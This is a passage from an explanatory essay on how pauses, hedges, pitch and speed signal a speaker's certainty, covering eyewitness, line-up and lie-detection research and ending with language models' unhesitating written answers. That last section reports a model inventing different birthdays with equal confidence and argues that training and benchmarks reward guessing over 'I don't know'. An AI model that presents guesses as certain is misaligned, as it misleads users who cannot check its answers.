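| 3 | −40 | −10 | +1 | 0 |
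| 4 | −110 | +20 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −55 | +40 | 0 | 0 |

This listener always chose the version with the lower final pitch, so the average final pitches differ by 95 cents. Loudness in the middle of the word did not affect the choices, and its averages are the same. With only four pairs, the averages for an irrelevant feature could easily differ by chance, which is why the real experiment needed hundreds. It recruited twenty French listeners, and nineteen completed it.

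Speakers sounded certain to these listeners when their pitch fell, the word began loudly and the speech was fast. Steady pitch and speed also made them sound more certain, while average pitch made no detectable difference. People seem able to use most of these cues without being able to describe them. When the researchers asked forty other listeners whether a person who is certain speaks with a rising or a falling tone, they did not clearly agree.

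Listeners' standards match what speakers do in two respects out of three:

| | Speakers, single words | What sounds certain to listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch at the end | Lower when sure | Falling |
| Loudness | Louder when right | Louder, especially at the start |
| Speed | Slower when sure | Faster |

Listeners who applied their usual standard for speed to the flashed words would have mistaken sure speakers for unsure ones. They presumably learned that standard from longer speech, where it works.

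Like Brennan and Williams's edited recordings, these random words measure which cues listeners use but not how accurate the listeners are. Reverse correlation also can't reveal the effect of a feature that the experimenters don't vary, and Goupil and colleagues did not vary whether the voice was breathy, slack or tense. The speaker told to sound doubtful or confident was breathy or slack in 95 per cent of her doubtful words and tense in 95 per cent of her confident ones, so the profile may lack a cue that listeners use.

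### Other languages, and memory for words

Goupil and colleagues next applied the average profile to recordings and played them to new listeners. Of twenty French listeners who rated how certain the speaker was, seventeen gave reliably higher ratings to words with the certain-sounding profile, and none did the reverse. The researchers then tested 22 English speakers and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French. Both groups rated the words much as the French listeners had, as did a group of twelve people with various first languages.

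The researchers argue that the profile comes from the physical effects of mental effort on speech, not from a convention learned with each language. The results fit that view, but English, French and Spanish are related languages in which statements usually end on a falling pitch, so listeners could have learned the same rule separately in each.

Goupil and colleagues note that languages that use pitch to distinguish words would be a harder test. *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels* examined one such Chinese dialect. Speakers' average pitch was highest when they tried to sound unconfident, as in earlier studies of English sentences. That doesn't show what speakers of the dialect listen for, and people who try to sound unsure may not sound like people who are. Average pitch is probably easier to change on purpose than how pitch rises and falls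 within a word, which could explain why it varied with confidence in acted speech but not when Goupil and Aucouturier's speakers were alone.

The forty French listeners also took a memory test, before anyone had mentioned certainty or tone of voice. They heard six invented words in a row and then picked the one they had heard from three written words. They remembered words with the doubtful profile slightly better than the certain-sounding ones. Their sensitivity score, on which 0 means guessing, was 1.80 for the doubtful words and 1.68 for the certain ones, and they responded about 50 milliseconds faster to the doubtful words.

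Listeners must have registered tone even though the task didn't require it, but they may not have heard it as doubt. A rising, unsteady word may just stand out, and the experiment didn't include words that sounded equally unusual in some other way. The test also covered only a few seconds. If the advantage lasted, listeners would better remember the claims they had most reason to question.

### Unsure or lying

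The nineteen listeners in the first experiment came for two sessions a week apart. In one they chose which of two versions sounded more certain, and in the other they chose which speaker in the same pairs seemed to be lying. The two profiles were very similar, and words that sounded uncertain in one session tended to sound dishonest in the other.

The choices agreed in 61 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. Even within a session, listeners who heard the same pair twice made the same choice only 70 per cent of the time for certainty and 66 per cent for honesty. If they had used exactly the same standard in both sessions, we might therefore expect agreement of about 68 per cent. So the two standards overlap a good deal but may not be identical, and nineteen listeners are too few to rule out moderate differences between the profiles.

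Goupil and colleagues attribute the overlap to effort. Searching for a half-known word takes effort, and lying may too, so both could disturb the voice in similar ways. The evidence on whether liars actually sound like this is mixed. But if both groups end on a rising tone equally often, a listener can't use the rise to tell them apart. If honest but unsure speakers also outnumber liars nine to one, a listener who suspects a lie whenever they hear the rise will be wrong nine times out of ten.

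This may happen less often outside the laboratory than the first experiment suggests, because listeners had to say which of two speakers was lying. They couldn't answer that neither was, or that one just sounded hesitant. With no other evidence, they may have relied on the features they use to judge certainty.

Listeners' beliefs about the situation also affect how they interpret a voice. Goupil and colleagues told another twenty French listeners that the recordings came from a poker game in which players sometimes bluffed, and asked how likely each speaker was to be lying. Eight rated the doubtful-sounding words as more dishonest. Seven did the opposite, apparently because they expected a bluffer to sound confident, and five showed no reliable preference. Most of the listeners responded to the same features of the voice but disagreed about whether sounding sure was a reason to trust the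 speaker.

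## Eyewitnesses: pauses and hedges as evidence of correct memory

A witness's confidence matters to a detective only as far as it helps the detective judge whether the witness is right. To test whether pauses and hedges help with that judgment, researchers at Stockholm University showed people a film of a staged crime and interviewed them about it. The researchers could check statements such as "he wore sneakers" against the film, and they left out statements that nobody could check, such as "he was cold". The witnesses were trying to tell the truth, so these experiments concern honest mistakes, not lies.

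Lindholm, Jönsson and Liuzza reported two studies in *Retrieval Effort Cues Predict Eyewitness Accuracy* (2018). In both, witnesses paused more, hedged more and used more fillers when they got a detail wrong. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson repeated the procedure with 22 psychology students in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* (2019). The students watched a one-minute film of a man walking up to another man at a bus stop and stabbing him. They recounted what they had seen, then answered open questions, such as how the first man was dressed. Afterwards the experimenter read their details back to them, and they rated how sure they were of each one, from 0 to 100 per cent.

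In the largest experiment, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022, *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*) interviewed 56 people about a film of two attackers and a victim, once straight after they watched it and again two weeks later.

In both the 2019 and 2022 experiments, coders counted a pause only if it lasted more than two seconds, before or during a statement. They counted sounds such as "uh" and "hm" separately from phrases such as "well", "you know" and "let's see".

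### What wrong statements sounded like

In 2019 the students were right in 375 of the 478 statements that Gustafsson and colleagues analysed. (The paper's text gives 275, but only 375 fits its statistical models.) Those models imply the following chances that a statement was right, taking long pauses and hedges one at a time:

| Number in the statement | Long pauses | Hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 85% |
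| 1 | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 42% | 61% |
| 3 | 21% | 45% |

The bottom rows are less certain because presumably few statements contained three long pauses. In the middle rows, which matter more in practice, a statement with one long pause or two hedges was still more likely to be right than wrong.

Witnesses also began correct statements sooner, but the exact response latency predicted accuracy less well than a cruder measure, the number of long pauses. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that this is because witnesses keep remembering while they speak. A witness who promptly says "he had a" and then pauses for three seconds before "green hat" has a short latency, even though the hat was hard to recall.

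Fillers such as "uh" gave inconsistent results. They were more common in wrong statements in 2018 and showed no reliable difference in 2019. In 2022 they were slightly more common in correct statements, and Gustafsson and colleagues concluded that they are not a reliable sign of accuracy. This may be because witnesses, unlike students giving one-word answers, also hesitate over how to build a sentence. False starts and drawn-out words, which the researchers first counted in 2022, did not predict accuracy either.

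### Do they add anything to the witness's own confidence?

A detective can ask how sure a witness is, so pauses and hedges add information only if they still predict accuracy among statements with the same confidence rating. The table gives each feature's odds ratio and 95 per cent interval from the two later experiments. An odds ratio of 0.70 means that a statement one standard deviation higher on that feature has 0.70 times the odds of being right, with the table's other features held constant.

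| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses | 0.70 (0.56–0.89) | 0.92 (0.86–0.98) |
| Hedges | 0.75 (0.58–0.97) | 0.82 (0.77–0.87) |
| "Well", "you know" | 0.93 (0.75–1.17) | 1.04 (0.98–1.11) |
| "Uh", "hm" | not included | 1.08 (1.02–1.17) |
| Stated confidence | 1.47 (1.11–1.94) | 1.80 (1.68–1.93) |

Long pauses and hedges added information beyond confidence in both experiments, but much less in the larger one. In 2019, adding the speech features to a model that already contained confidence improved its fit by about two thirds as much as confidence alone had. In 2022, the improvement was about a tenth as much. In 2018, by contrast, confidence added nothing once the researchers had taken the speech features into account. The 2022 estimates deserve the most weight because they come from 5,918 statements.

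In the model used by Gustafsson and colleagues, each hedge lowers the odds of accurate recall by 29 per cent. They write that it lowers the likelihood by that much, which overstates the effect. If a statement without a hedge or a long pause has an 80 per cent chance of being right, one hedge lowers that to about 74 per cent, and one long pause to about 77. In the same model, a hedge has about the same effect as a confidence rating 13 or 14 points lower.

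Witnesses' stated confidence is a good sign of correct memory, but it is also fallible. In the first interview, witnesses said they were 100 per cent confident in 61 per cent of their correct statements and 26 per cent of their wrong ones. About three quarters of all the statements were correct, so roughly 87 per cent of those that witnesses called certain would have been right.

The researchers also estimated that pauses and hedges accounted for 57 per cent of the link between accuracy and confidence in 2019 and 23 per cent in 2022, whereas in 2018 hedges alone had accounted for the whole link. They take these results as support for Koriat's view that people judge their memories by how easily they come to mind.

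A witness who says "I think it was green" is already reporting low confidence, so hedges and confidence ratings are strongly linked partly because both measure the same doubt. Long pauses are better evidence for Koriat's view.

The statistical models allowed for differences between witnesses but not between details, so differences between details may explain some of the results, as with easy and hard quiz questions.

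### Judging other people's testimony

Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson next asked whether other people could use these features. In two experiments, published in 2021 as *Judging the accuracy of eyewitness testimonies using retrieval effort cues*, participants read transcripts of testimony and judged which statements were accurate. According to the summary on Stockholm University's page on Philip Gustafsson, participants did better than chance in both experiments, though the researchers still call the task difficult. Participants also relied to some extent on signs of effort without being instructed to.

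Telling participants about the signs reliably improved their judgements only in the second experiment. The researchers also calculated that someone who relied only on the signs would have done substantially better than the participants at best, and equally well at worst. Following a fixed rule keeps a reader from weighing a hedge heavily in one statement and overlooking it in the next.

Chance is a low bar, however, because a reader who believed every statement in the 2022 experiment would have been right about three quarters of the time. Rejecting a statement improves on that only if the statement is more likely to be wrong than right. In the 2019 figures, this was true only of statements with at least two long pauses or three hedges. Pauses and hedges may therefore be more useful for deciding which details to check first than for deciding which to believe.

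In the first of the 2021 experiments, detectives, police students and laypeople did about equally well, but an earlier study by Lindholm had found that police officers judged better. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants in that earlier study also did better with written transcripts than with video, perhaps because viewers attend to unreliable signs. The Tilburg viewers had done best with both sound and picture, but they were judging how sure the speaker felt. Seeing the speaker's face may be little help in judging whether the speaker is right.

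Transcripts leave out how witnesses sound. Correct statements tend to be spoken faster, with shorter pauses, but the evidence is not entirely consistent. Gustafsson, Laukka and Lindholm (2023) measured 16 features of witnesses' voices in two studies, and the second did not directly replicate the first. Their combined data also linked correct statements to a higher pitch.

### Choosing a face from a line-up

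A witness at a line-up may say very little, so researchers have concentrated on how long the choice takes. *Eyewitness Identification Accuracy and Response Latency* (Weber, Brewer and colleagues, 2004) confirmed with data from 3,213 participants that correct identifications are faster than mistaken ones. A witness who recognises the culprit can stop at that face, while one who doesn't may compare the faces and settle for the closest match.

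In 2002, Dunning and Perretta claimed that a time limit of 10 to 12 seconds best separated correct identifications from mistaken ones, and that nearly 90 per cent of the identifications made within it were correct. Police could apply such a rule by timing the witness. But when Weber and colleagues looked for the best limit in each of their experiments, it ranged from 5 to 29 seconds, and even the best limit often failed to separate correct identifications from mistaken ones well.

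Brewer, Caon and colleagues (2006), in *Eyewitness identification accuracy and response latency*, varied the time between the event and the line-up, and the size of the line-up. The time limit that best separated correct from mistaken identifications was longer when witnesses took longer overall. For example, suppose correct identifications from a small line-up take 6 to 11 seconds and mistaken ones take 13 to 20, so that a 12-second limit separates them perfectly. If a larger line-up adds 8 seconds to every decision, the correct identifications take 14 to 19 seconds, and all of them exceed that limit.

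Brewer and colleagues also found that identifications within the best limit were much less accurate than Dunning and Perretta had reported. As with fillers on an easy or a hard quiz, the share of fast identifications that are correct depends partly on how many identifications are mistaken overall. Suppose 70 per cent of correct identifications and 30 per cent of mistaken ones fall within the limit. If 60 out of 100 identifications are correct, 42 correct and 12 mistaken ones are fast, so 78 per cent of the fast ones are correct. If only 30 are correct, 21 of each are fast, and the figure is 50 per cent. When the culprit is missing from a line-up, every identification is mistaken, however quick. Police don't know how often this happens, so they can't know which situation they are in.

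Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed more than thirty years of research and concluded that adults who are highly confident when they identify a suspect from a line-up are remarkably accurate. The conclusion applies to a first, fair test in which the person running the line-up doesn't influence the choice and the witness states their confidence immediately, but not to a witness who first sounds certain in court months later.

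### Rehearsal, repeated questions and time

Anything that makes a wrong memory easier to retrieve should make it sound more like a right one. In an experiment described by Gustafsson and colleagues, Kelley and Lindsay (1993) showed people possible answers to general-knowledge questions before asking the questions. Seeing an answer beforehand made people give it more quickly and confidently, whether it was right or wrong.

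Rehearsing a story could have a similar effect. Correct memories usually come easily from the start, so practice improves them little, but it can make wrong ones much more fluent. Suppose three quarters of a witness's statements are right, and that long pauses occur in 10 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. A statement without a long pause then has an 82 per cent chance of being right. If rehearsal reduces the two rates to 5 and 10 per cent, that chance falls to 76 per cent, barely above the 75 per cent for a statement picked at random.

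The 2022 experiment tested this by having half of the witnesses write down everything they remembered four times between the two interviews. Afterwards, their confidence in wrong statements was 6.5 points higher than in the first interview, while their confidence in correct ones had hardly changed. The gap between the two had narrowed, but confidence still predicted accuracy.

Pauses and hedges held up better. They became less common in the second interview but still predicted errors. Gustafsson and colleagues found no reliable sign that rehearsal weakened this relation, though their data leaned slightly that way, so a modest weakening remains possible.

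When asked to tell the story freely, witnesses who had rehearsed also gave about 12 more correct details than before and 5 more wrong ones. Nearly a third of the added details were wrong, compared with about a sixth of all the details that witnesses volunteered in the experiment. The total number of details, including answers to questions, did not rise reliably, so rehearsal may mainly have led witnesses to volunteer details they would otherwise have given only when questioned.

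Time alone might also weaken the relation, because wrong memories that are hard to retrieve probably disappear first, leaving the fluent ones. The experiment was a weak test of this, because even the witnesses who didn't rehearse had practice. In the first interview they told the story, answered questions and heard their own details read back. They returned to the same room two weeks later and had forgotten little. Researchers would need a group with no earlier interview to find out how well pauses and hedges indicate correct memory when police first reach a witness after two weeks.

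The laboratory witnesses also faced easier conditions than many real ones. They knew they were about to watch a crime, they were in no danger, and nobody gave them false information afterwards. A witness who has talked to other witnesses or heard leading questions could fluently report a false memory, and this experiment did not test that.

### Comparing a witness with themselves

People differ in how often they hedge, whatever they remember. In the 2022 study, the two randomly assigned groups of witnesses differed in their pauses and hedges even in the first interview, before any rehearsal. Gustafsson and colleagues take this as a sign of considerable variation between individuals. Rehearsal alone therefore can't explain why the group that rehearsed had a lower overall rate of pauses and hedges.

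An invented example shows how such habits affect the evidence. Anna and Bea each make 100 statements and get 80 right. Anna hedges 10 per cent of her right statements and 30 per cent of her wrong ones. Bea hedges 50 per cent of her right statements and 75 per cent of her wrong ones.

| | Hedged statements | Share right | Unhedged statements | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 14 | 57% | 86 | 84% |
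| Bea | 55 | 73% | 45 | 89% |

Each woman's hedged answers are more likely to be wrong than her unhedged ones. But Bea hedges almost four times as often as Anna and is exactly as accurate, so a listener who trusts Anna more because she hedges less has mistaken a habit of speech for a better memory.

The Stockholm researchers analysed individual statements and grouped them by witness, which is closer to comparing Anna with herself than to comparing her with Bea. But their published models don't fully separate the two comparisons. If habitual hedgers are no less accurate than other people, mixing the comparisons weakens the measured relation, and pauses and hedges would be better signs of accuracy within one witness's testimony than the published figures suggest. If habitual hedgers have worse memories, the figures could overstate how well these signs work within one witness's testimony. Researchers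 could find out by comparing the pauses and hedges in each statement with that witness's own average.

A detective can do something similar in a long interview by noting how often the witness says "I think" about details that other evidence has confirmed. A juror who hears a few minutes of testimony has little chance to learn the witness's habits, and by then the witness has probably told the story several times.

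## Bluffing, nerves and speaking style: when delivery misleads

The quiz players and laboratory witnesses had little to gain by sounding surer than they felt, but a salesperson, a financial adviser or a suspect in a police interview may have a lot to gain. Their delivery is a reliable signal only if faking confidence is difficult or has bad consequences for them.

### The price of being caught

Speakers who sound confident may lose credibility if they turn out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. The Psychologist describes one of their two experiments, in which a confident and an unconfident witness gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but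 after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it gave participants some idea of how reliable each witness's confidence was. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, who also used conflicting witnesses to an accident, think people trust confidence by default because they assume confident people tend to be right. Once they can see how well someone's confidence matches the facts, they judge by that instead. Young children apparently don't do this. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds considered both a person's confidence and accuracy, but only adults rated people lower for poor calibration.

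This penalty deters bluffing only if listeners discover the error. In the earlier example about saving face, listeners discovered every mistake. A confident answer gained the speaker 3 points of esteem if right and lost 3 if wrong, while a hedged answer gained 2 or lost 1. Now suppose listeners discover only a share q of the wrong answers and take the rest for right ones. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the speaker's chance of being caught is c = (1 − p)q. A confident answer is then worth 3 − 6c on average and a hedged one 2 − 3c, so hedging is better only when c exceeds one third. A speaker with an even chance of being right does better by hedging only if listeners discover more than two thirds of wrong answers. If they discover less than a third, even someone who has made the answer up does better by sounding certain.

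Listeners also have to remember who was wrong. This was easier in the accident experiment, where the researchers pointed out the mistake and participants had only two witnesses to keep track of. Someone who hears dozens of confident claims in a week may remember a claim and forget who made it. Even when the listener remembers, there may be no chance to use the lesson. A tourist who follows a stranger's confident but wrong directions soon finds out, but will probably never meet the stranger again.

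### Sounding sure without saying so

The penalty also depends on how the speaker showed confidence. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked people to choose a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. Some participants read what two candidates had said about their results in a practice round, where one claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people and the other thought he had probably scored below average. Others saw the candidates talk about themselves, such as where they came from, but not about the game. In this version, the confident candidate sprawled across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Everyone then learned that the two candidates had done equally badly or, in the experiment with live meetings, that both were average. The table gives the share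 who chose the confident candidate.

| Candidates | Confidence shown by | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, on video | Words | 68% | 40% |
| Men, on video | Manner | 69% | 67% |
| Women, on video | Words | 69% | 38% |
| Women, on video | Manner | 71% | 66% |
| Men, met in person | Words | 60% | 37% |
| Men, met in person | Manner | 66% | 65% |

(Participants in the "words" groups read the statements and saw no video or live candidate.)

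Speakers who boasted in words lost credibility once the results were known, but those who only acted confident lost almost none. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since nobody can say exactly what a speaker is claiming with a loud voice or a relaxed posture. In another experiment, both candidates responded to their poor results by saying they had never been confident. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the confident candidate's credibility at 3.63 if he had shown his confidence only by his manner, and 2.33 if he had put it into words.

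The comparison is a little unfair to the boasters, because the candidates who showed confidence through their manner hadn't been talking about the game. So the researchers filmed two men tapping answers into a tablet, one nodding and the other hesitating. They told some participants that the men were doing the practice round and told others that the men were rating products online. The share who chose the confident man fell from 83 to 47 per cent in the practice-round group, but only from 77 to 63 per cent in the product-rating group.

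A firm "Goethe" in reply to a quiz question is closer to the first case, because the tone clearly belongs to the answer. In another experiment, business advisers announced decisions in a firm or hesitant voice. After a bad decision, the confident adviser lost more ground with participants who could hear which decision his tone went with than with those who watched without sound, though those without sound also missed everything else he said. A bluffer who sounds certain about a particular answer therefore runs some risk, though the confident man with the tablet only fell level with the cautious one. Adding "I'm certain" would probably increase the risk.

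### Hesitation mistaken for lying

A listener who can't check an answer may try to detect a bluff from the speaker's delivery. The experiments with randomly altered words found that voices that sound unsure also tend to sound dishonest.

*Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* (Loy, Rohde and Corley, 2018) tested whether liars show signs of mental difficulty, such as hesitating, in a two-player game. Both players saw a pair of pictures, but only the speaker knew which one hid some treasure. The speaker described where it was and tried to mislead the listener, who had to decide whether to believe the description. Listeners tended to suspect a lie when the speaker showed signs of difficulty, but speakers were less likely to show these signs when they were lying. Listeners would therefore have done better to ignore hesitation than to rely on it.

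The speakers may have known what listeners expect of liars and deliberately avoided it. Their lie was also easy, since they only had to say the treasure was with the other picture. Inventing an alibi takes more work, and someone who does it on the spot may be unable to hide the effort.

Listeners form these suspicions quickly. In versions of the game with recorded speakers, listeners looked and moved their mouse pointers towards the picture the speaker named when the description was fluent, and towards the other picture when it was disfluent. This difference appeared soon after they began to hear the name.

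Ziano and Wang (2020) found in *Slow Lies* that a delay alone also arouses suspicion. They had 1,133 people listen to short exchanges in which someone said they had liked a friend's cake or denied stealing money from their employer. They used the same recordings throughout and inserted silences of different lengths before the reply. Replies after one second seemed about as sincere as immediate ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, sincerity ratings were 0.41 points lower after two seconds and 0.83 lower after five. A ten-second delay was hardly worse than five.

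In a second experiment, 562 people watched videos of an actor playing a suspect who denied a theft. They judged the suspect guilty 40 per cent of the time when he denied it at once, and 73 per cent when he waited about five seconds. Participants had no other evidence, so the delay probably influenced them more than it would in a real case. Their suspicion has some basis, since Ziano and Wang cite laboratory and field research in which people answered more slowly when they lied. But an innocent person may also pause because the accusation shocked them or they didn't hear the question clearly.

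People do make some allowance for innocent delays. Ziano and Wang described a man who denied an offence either immediately or after ten seconds, and varied what he was accused of and when it had happened. The delay lowered his rated sincerity by the following number of points:

| | Earlier today | Ten years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing candy | 1.62 | 0.46 |
| Murder | 1.04 | 0.83 |

The delay did the least harm in the one case where an honest speaker might have to search their memory. It also did less harm when the answer was unwelcome. When a friend took 15 seconds to call a cake "really good", the delay lowered the friend's perceived sincerity by 1.17 points, but when the verdict was "really bad" the drop was only 0.43, presumably because people rarely make up insults. These participants read that there had been a delay, which made it hard to overlook. The questions were also all simple,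 and a pause before a hard question may seem reasonable.

Speakers can also hesitate because the truth is embarrassing. Someone who admits to eating "uh, some" of the biscuits probably remembers how many. Loy, Rohde and Corley (2019), in *Real-time social reasoning*, tested how listeners interpret such remarks. According to *Non-plural interpretations of some*, the listeners were more likely to settle early on the meaning "all" when "some" followed an "uh" and a larger amount would suggest greed. They seem to have taken the hesitation as a sign that the speaker had something to hide.

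### Rising tones and friendly silences

Speakers sounded less sure to Brennan and Williams's listeners when their answers ended on a rising tone. But in many varieties of English, people also end ordinary statements on a rise, which is called uptalk. Tomlinson and Fox Tree (2009), in *Talking it up*, give the example of a woman who ends on a rise when she says she doesn't think video games make people violent. She may doubt what she has said, or she may want her listener to wait for her reasons.

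The researchers played twenty students pairs of statements about celebrities and told them that the speakers might have muddled their facts. The first statement in each pair ended on a rise or a fall, and the researchers altered the pitch digitally so that students could hear the same statement either way. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the accuracy of the facts almost the same after a rise (4.68) as after a fall (4.62). They gave lower ratings when the speaker had drawn out the final syllable (4.36 compared with 4.94). But the statements with and without drawn-out endings were different sentences, so other differences between them may have contributed.

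This is compatible with Brennan and Williams. An answer to a quiz question is complete once the speaker has said "Goethe", so a rise can indicate little except doubt. After a statement in the middle of a conversation, a rise can mean that more is coming. In a second experiment, students pressed a button when they heard a particular word in the next sentence. They took 525 milliseconds on average after a drawn-out rise and 653 after a short one. Tomlinson and Fox Tree think a drawn-out rise directs attention to what comes next, while a short one makes listeners look back at what was just said. If so, the drawn-out rise helped listeners follow the conversation, but its length would also make the speaker seem less knowledgeable to them.

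What a silence means also depends on how well the speakers know each other. Scimex's *Silence may be awkward when talking to a stranger*, a news release about research at Dartmouth College, reports that gaps of more than two seconds marked moments when strangers felt disconnected but friends felt more connected. Friends had more of these gaps and filled more of them with genuine laughter. A two-second pause was also enough to make a stranger's compliment about a cake seem less sincere.

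A pause can even improve the listener's opinion of the speaker. *The Power of Pausing*, a paper on everyday conversations such as customer service calls, argues that pauses give listeners room to voice agreement, and that listeners who do so judge the speaker more favourably. People who only listen to recordings in an experiment can't do this, so their ratings may make pauses look more damaging than they are in conversation.

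### Who gets misjudged

Some people hesitate more than others regardless of what they know, and the difference can be linked to language, sex or class. Porupski, Dropuljić and Ljubešić (2026), in *Umm... With Transformers?*, used software to count fillers in almost 4,000 hours of parliamentary speech by 1,561 members. The average was 1.38 fillers a minute in Serbia, 1.82 in Croatia, 2.91 in the Czech Republic and 3.47 in Poland. A member who used three a minute would be unusually hesitant in the Serbian parliament but slightly less hesitant than average in the Polish one.

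Men used 47 per cent fewer fillers than women in the Croatian parliament and about 59 per cent fewer in the Serbian one, after allowing for age, speed and other differences. The researchers found no reliable difference in the other two parliaments. In conversational English, men tend to use more fillers than women. Porupski and colleagues cite a study in which men said 3.04 per 100 words and women 2.07. A listener who treats fillers as a sign of ignorance would therefore tend to underrate women in the Serbian parliament and men in an English conversation, without any evidence that either group knows less.

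Porupski and Ljubešić (2026), in *Opinionated, Hesitant and Stressed*, suggest that South Slavic parliaments may put different pressure on men and women to sound confident, or that rules on speaking time and seniority may affect who gives rehearsed speeches. They can't yet test these explanations, and they haven't accounted for how much members read from a prepared text. That could matter a great deal, because someone reading aloud has little reason to say "um" even if they don't understand the subject.

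When members spoke one syllable per second faster than usual, they used about 35 per cent fewer fillers. Members who normally spoke that much faster than their colleagues used only 12 per cent fewer. So fillers seem to reflect the difficulty of the moment more than a person's normal pace. Part of the link between speed and fillers is automatic, though, because the researchers divided syllables by the length of the whole recording, and every "um" makes the recording longer.

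The anthropologist William O'Barr and his colleagues noticed in recordings of American trials that witnesses of low social status often used a style the researchers called "powerless", with many hedges, hesitations, questioning tones and intensifiers such as "very". Erickson, Lind and colleagues (1978), in *Speech style and impression formation in a court setting*, then gave students the same evidence in either this style or a plainer, "powerful" one. The students found the witness less credible in the powerless style. The experiment changed all the features together, so it can't show which of them lowered the witness's credibility.

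The students' reaction has some basis, since the Stockholm witnesses did hedge more when they were wrong. But if a witness like Bea in the earlier example hedges because people of her class or region talk that way, a juror may doubt even the details she remembers perfectly.

People speaking a second language face the same problem. They may know the answer at once but need a few seconds to find the word for it or work out how to pronounce it. People who stutter usually know which word they want but can't get it out, so their blocks and repetitions aren't a sign that they failed to recall it. Listeners who treat hesitation as a sign of not knowing may think both groups ignorant, and those who treat it as a sign of lying may think them dishonest. Listeners who judge by hesitation are also more likely to believe a fluent speaker who has rehearsed a wrong answer.

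### Adjusting to a speaker

Listeners can try to disregard delivery when they know it is misleading. Ziano and Wang tested how well this works by telling some participants to ignore how quickly the suspect replied. Without the instruction, participants judged slow suspects guilty 75 per cent of the time and quick ones 31 per cent. With it, the figures were 60 and 35 per cent. (The paper's text gives 41 per cent for the last figure, but its table lists 100 guilty judgements out of 286.) The gap shrank from 44 points to 25, so the instruction removed less than half of the effect.

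Ziano and Wang suggest that courts could give jurors a transcript instead of a recording when a suspect has a good reason to answer slowly, such as a language barrier. A transcript would remove the pauses, but it would still include the hedges of a witness with a powerless style.

Telling listeners about the speaker may work better than telling them to ignore a cue. Tomlinson and Fox Tree repeated their word-spotting experiment after telling some students that the speakers were experts and others that they knew little about their subjects. Rising intonation and drawn-out syllables still affected students who thought they were hearing non-experts, but had no reliable effect on those who thought they were hearing experts. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, with about twenty students in each, so the difference between them could be partly chance. The experiment measured how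 quickly students spotted words, not whether they believed the speaker.

In earlier experiments, listeners adjusted to a speaker who couldn't recognise everyday objects, and to one who said "uh" before common words, by changing what they expected the speaker to name next. Judging whether a speaker's answers are right is harder, because the listener has to learn two things about that person.

A listener can fairly easily pick up how often a speaker hesitates. If one colleague says "um" in half of her answers and another in a fifth of his, the chance of hearing it in at least four of the next ten answers is about 83 per cent for her and about 12 per cent for him. It takes much longer to find out whether the "um"s go with mistakes, because someone who is right 80 per cent of the time gives only about two wrong answers in ten, and the listener has to discover which two they are.

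## Written answers from language models

A listener can learn over time how reliably a colleague's "um" signals doubt, but a language model's written answers usually don't include one. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge collection of text which words tend to follow which, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use one to write their replies. It can name the author of *Faust* correctly and the author of an obscure play incorrectly in the same even tone.

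Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The instruction did not allow a hedged answer, though the model could have declined to answer. A reader who saw only one reply could not have told from it that the next would be different.

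### Why the text doesn't hesitate

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. The calculation has about the same number of steps whether one token has a probability of 99 per cent or five tokens have 20 per cent each, so a guess takes about as long as a near certainty. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that response time is almost proportional to the number of tokens, although each token takes somewhat longer as the text grows.

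Readers can't rely on small differences in speed to judge whether a language model knows the answer. A pause may come from a busy server, a bad connection, or an app that holds text back and releases it in chunks. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), one participant who had to wait 20 seconds for each reply wondered whether the internet had cut off.

A model could still write "um" without pausing, but it has probably seen few good examples. Writers usually delete their false starts, so books, articles and web pages contain far fewer fillers than speech does, and those that remain are often jokes. Edited text does contain many hedges, such as "probably" and "may", so it explains the missing fillers in models' answers better than the missing hedges.

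Later stages of training may explain the missing hedges. Developers show people alternative answers and adjust the model towards the kind those people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that this rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which they didn't test. The first is that a model adjusted to please people may learn to sound too convincing, because people prefer long, detailed explanations. The second is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

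Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. On those nine, a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right improves a model's score on average.

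Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Always guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

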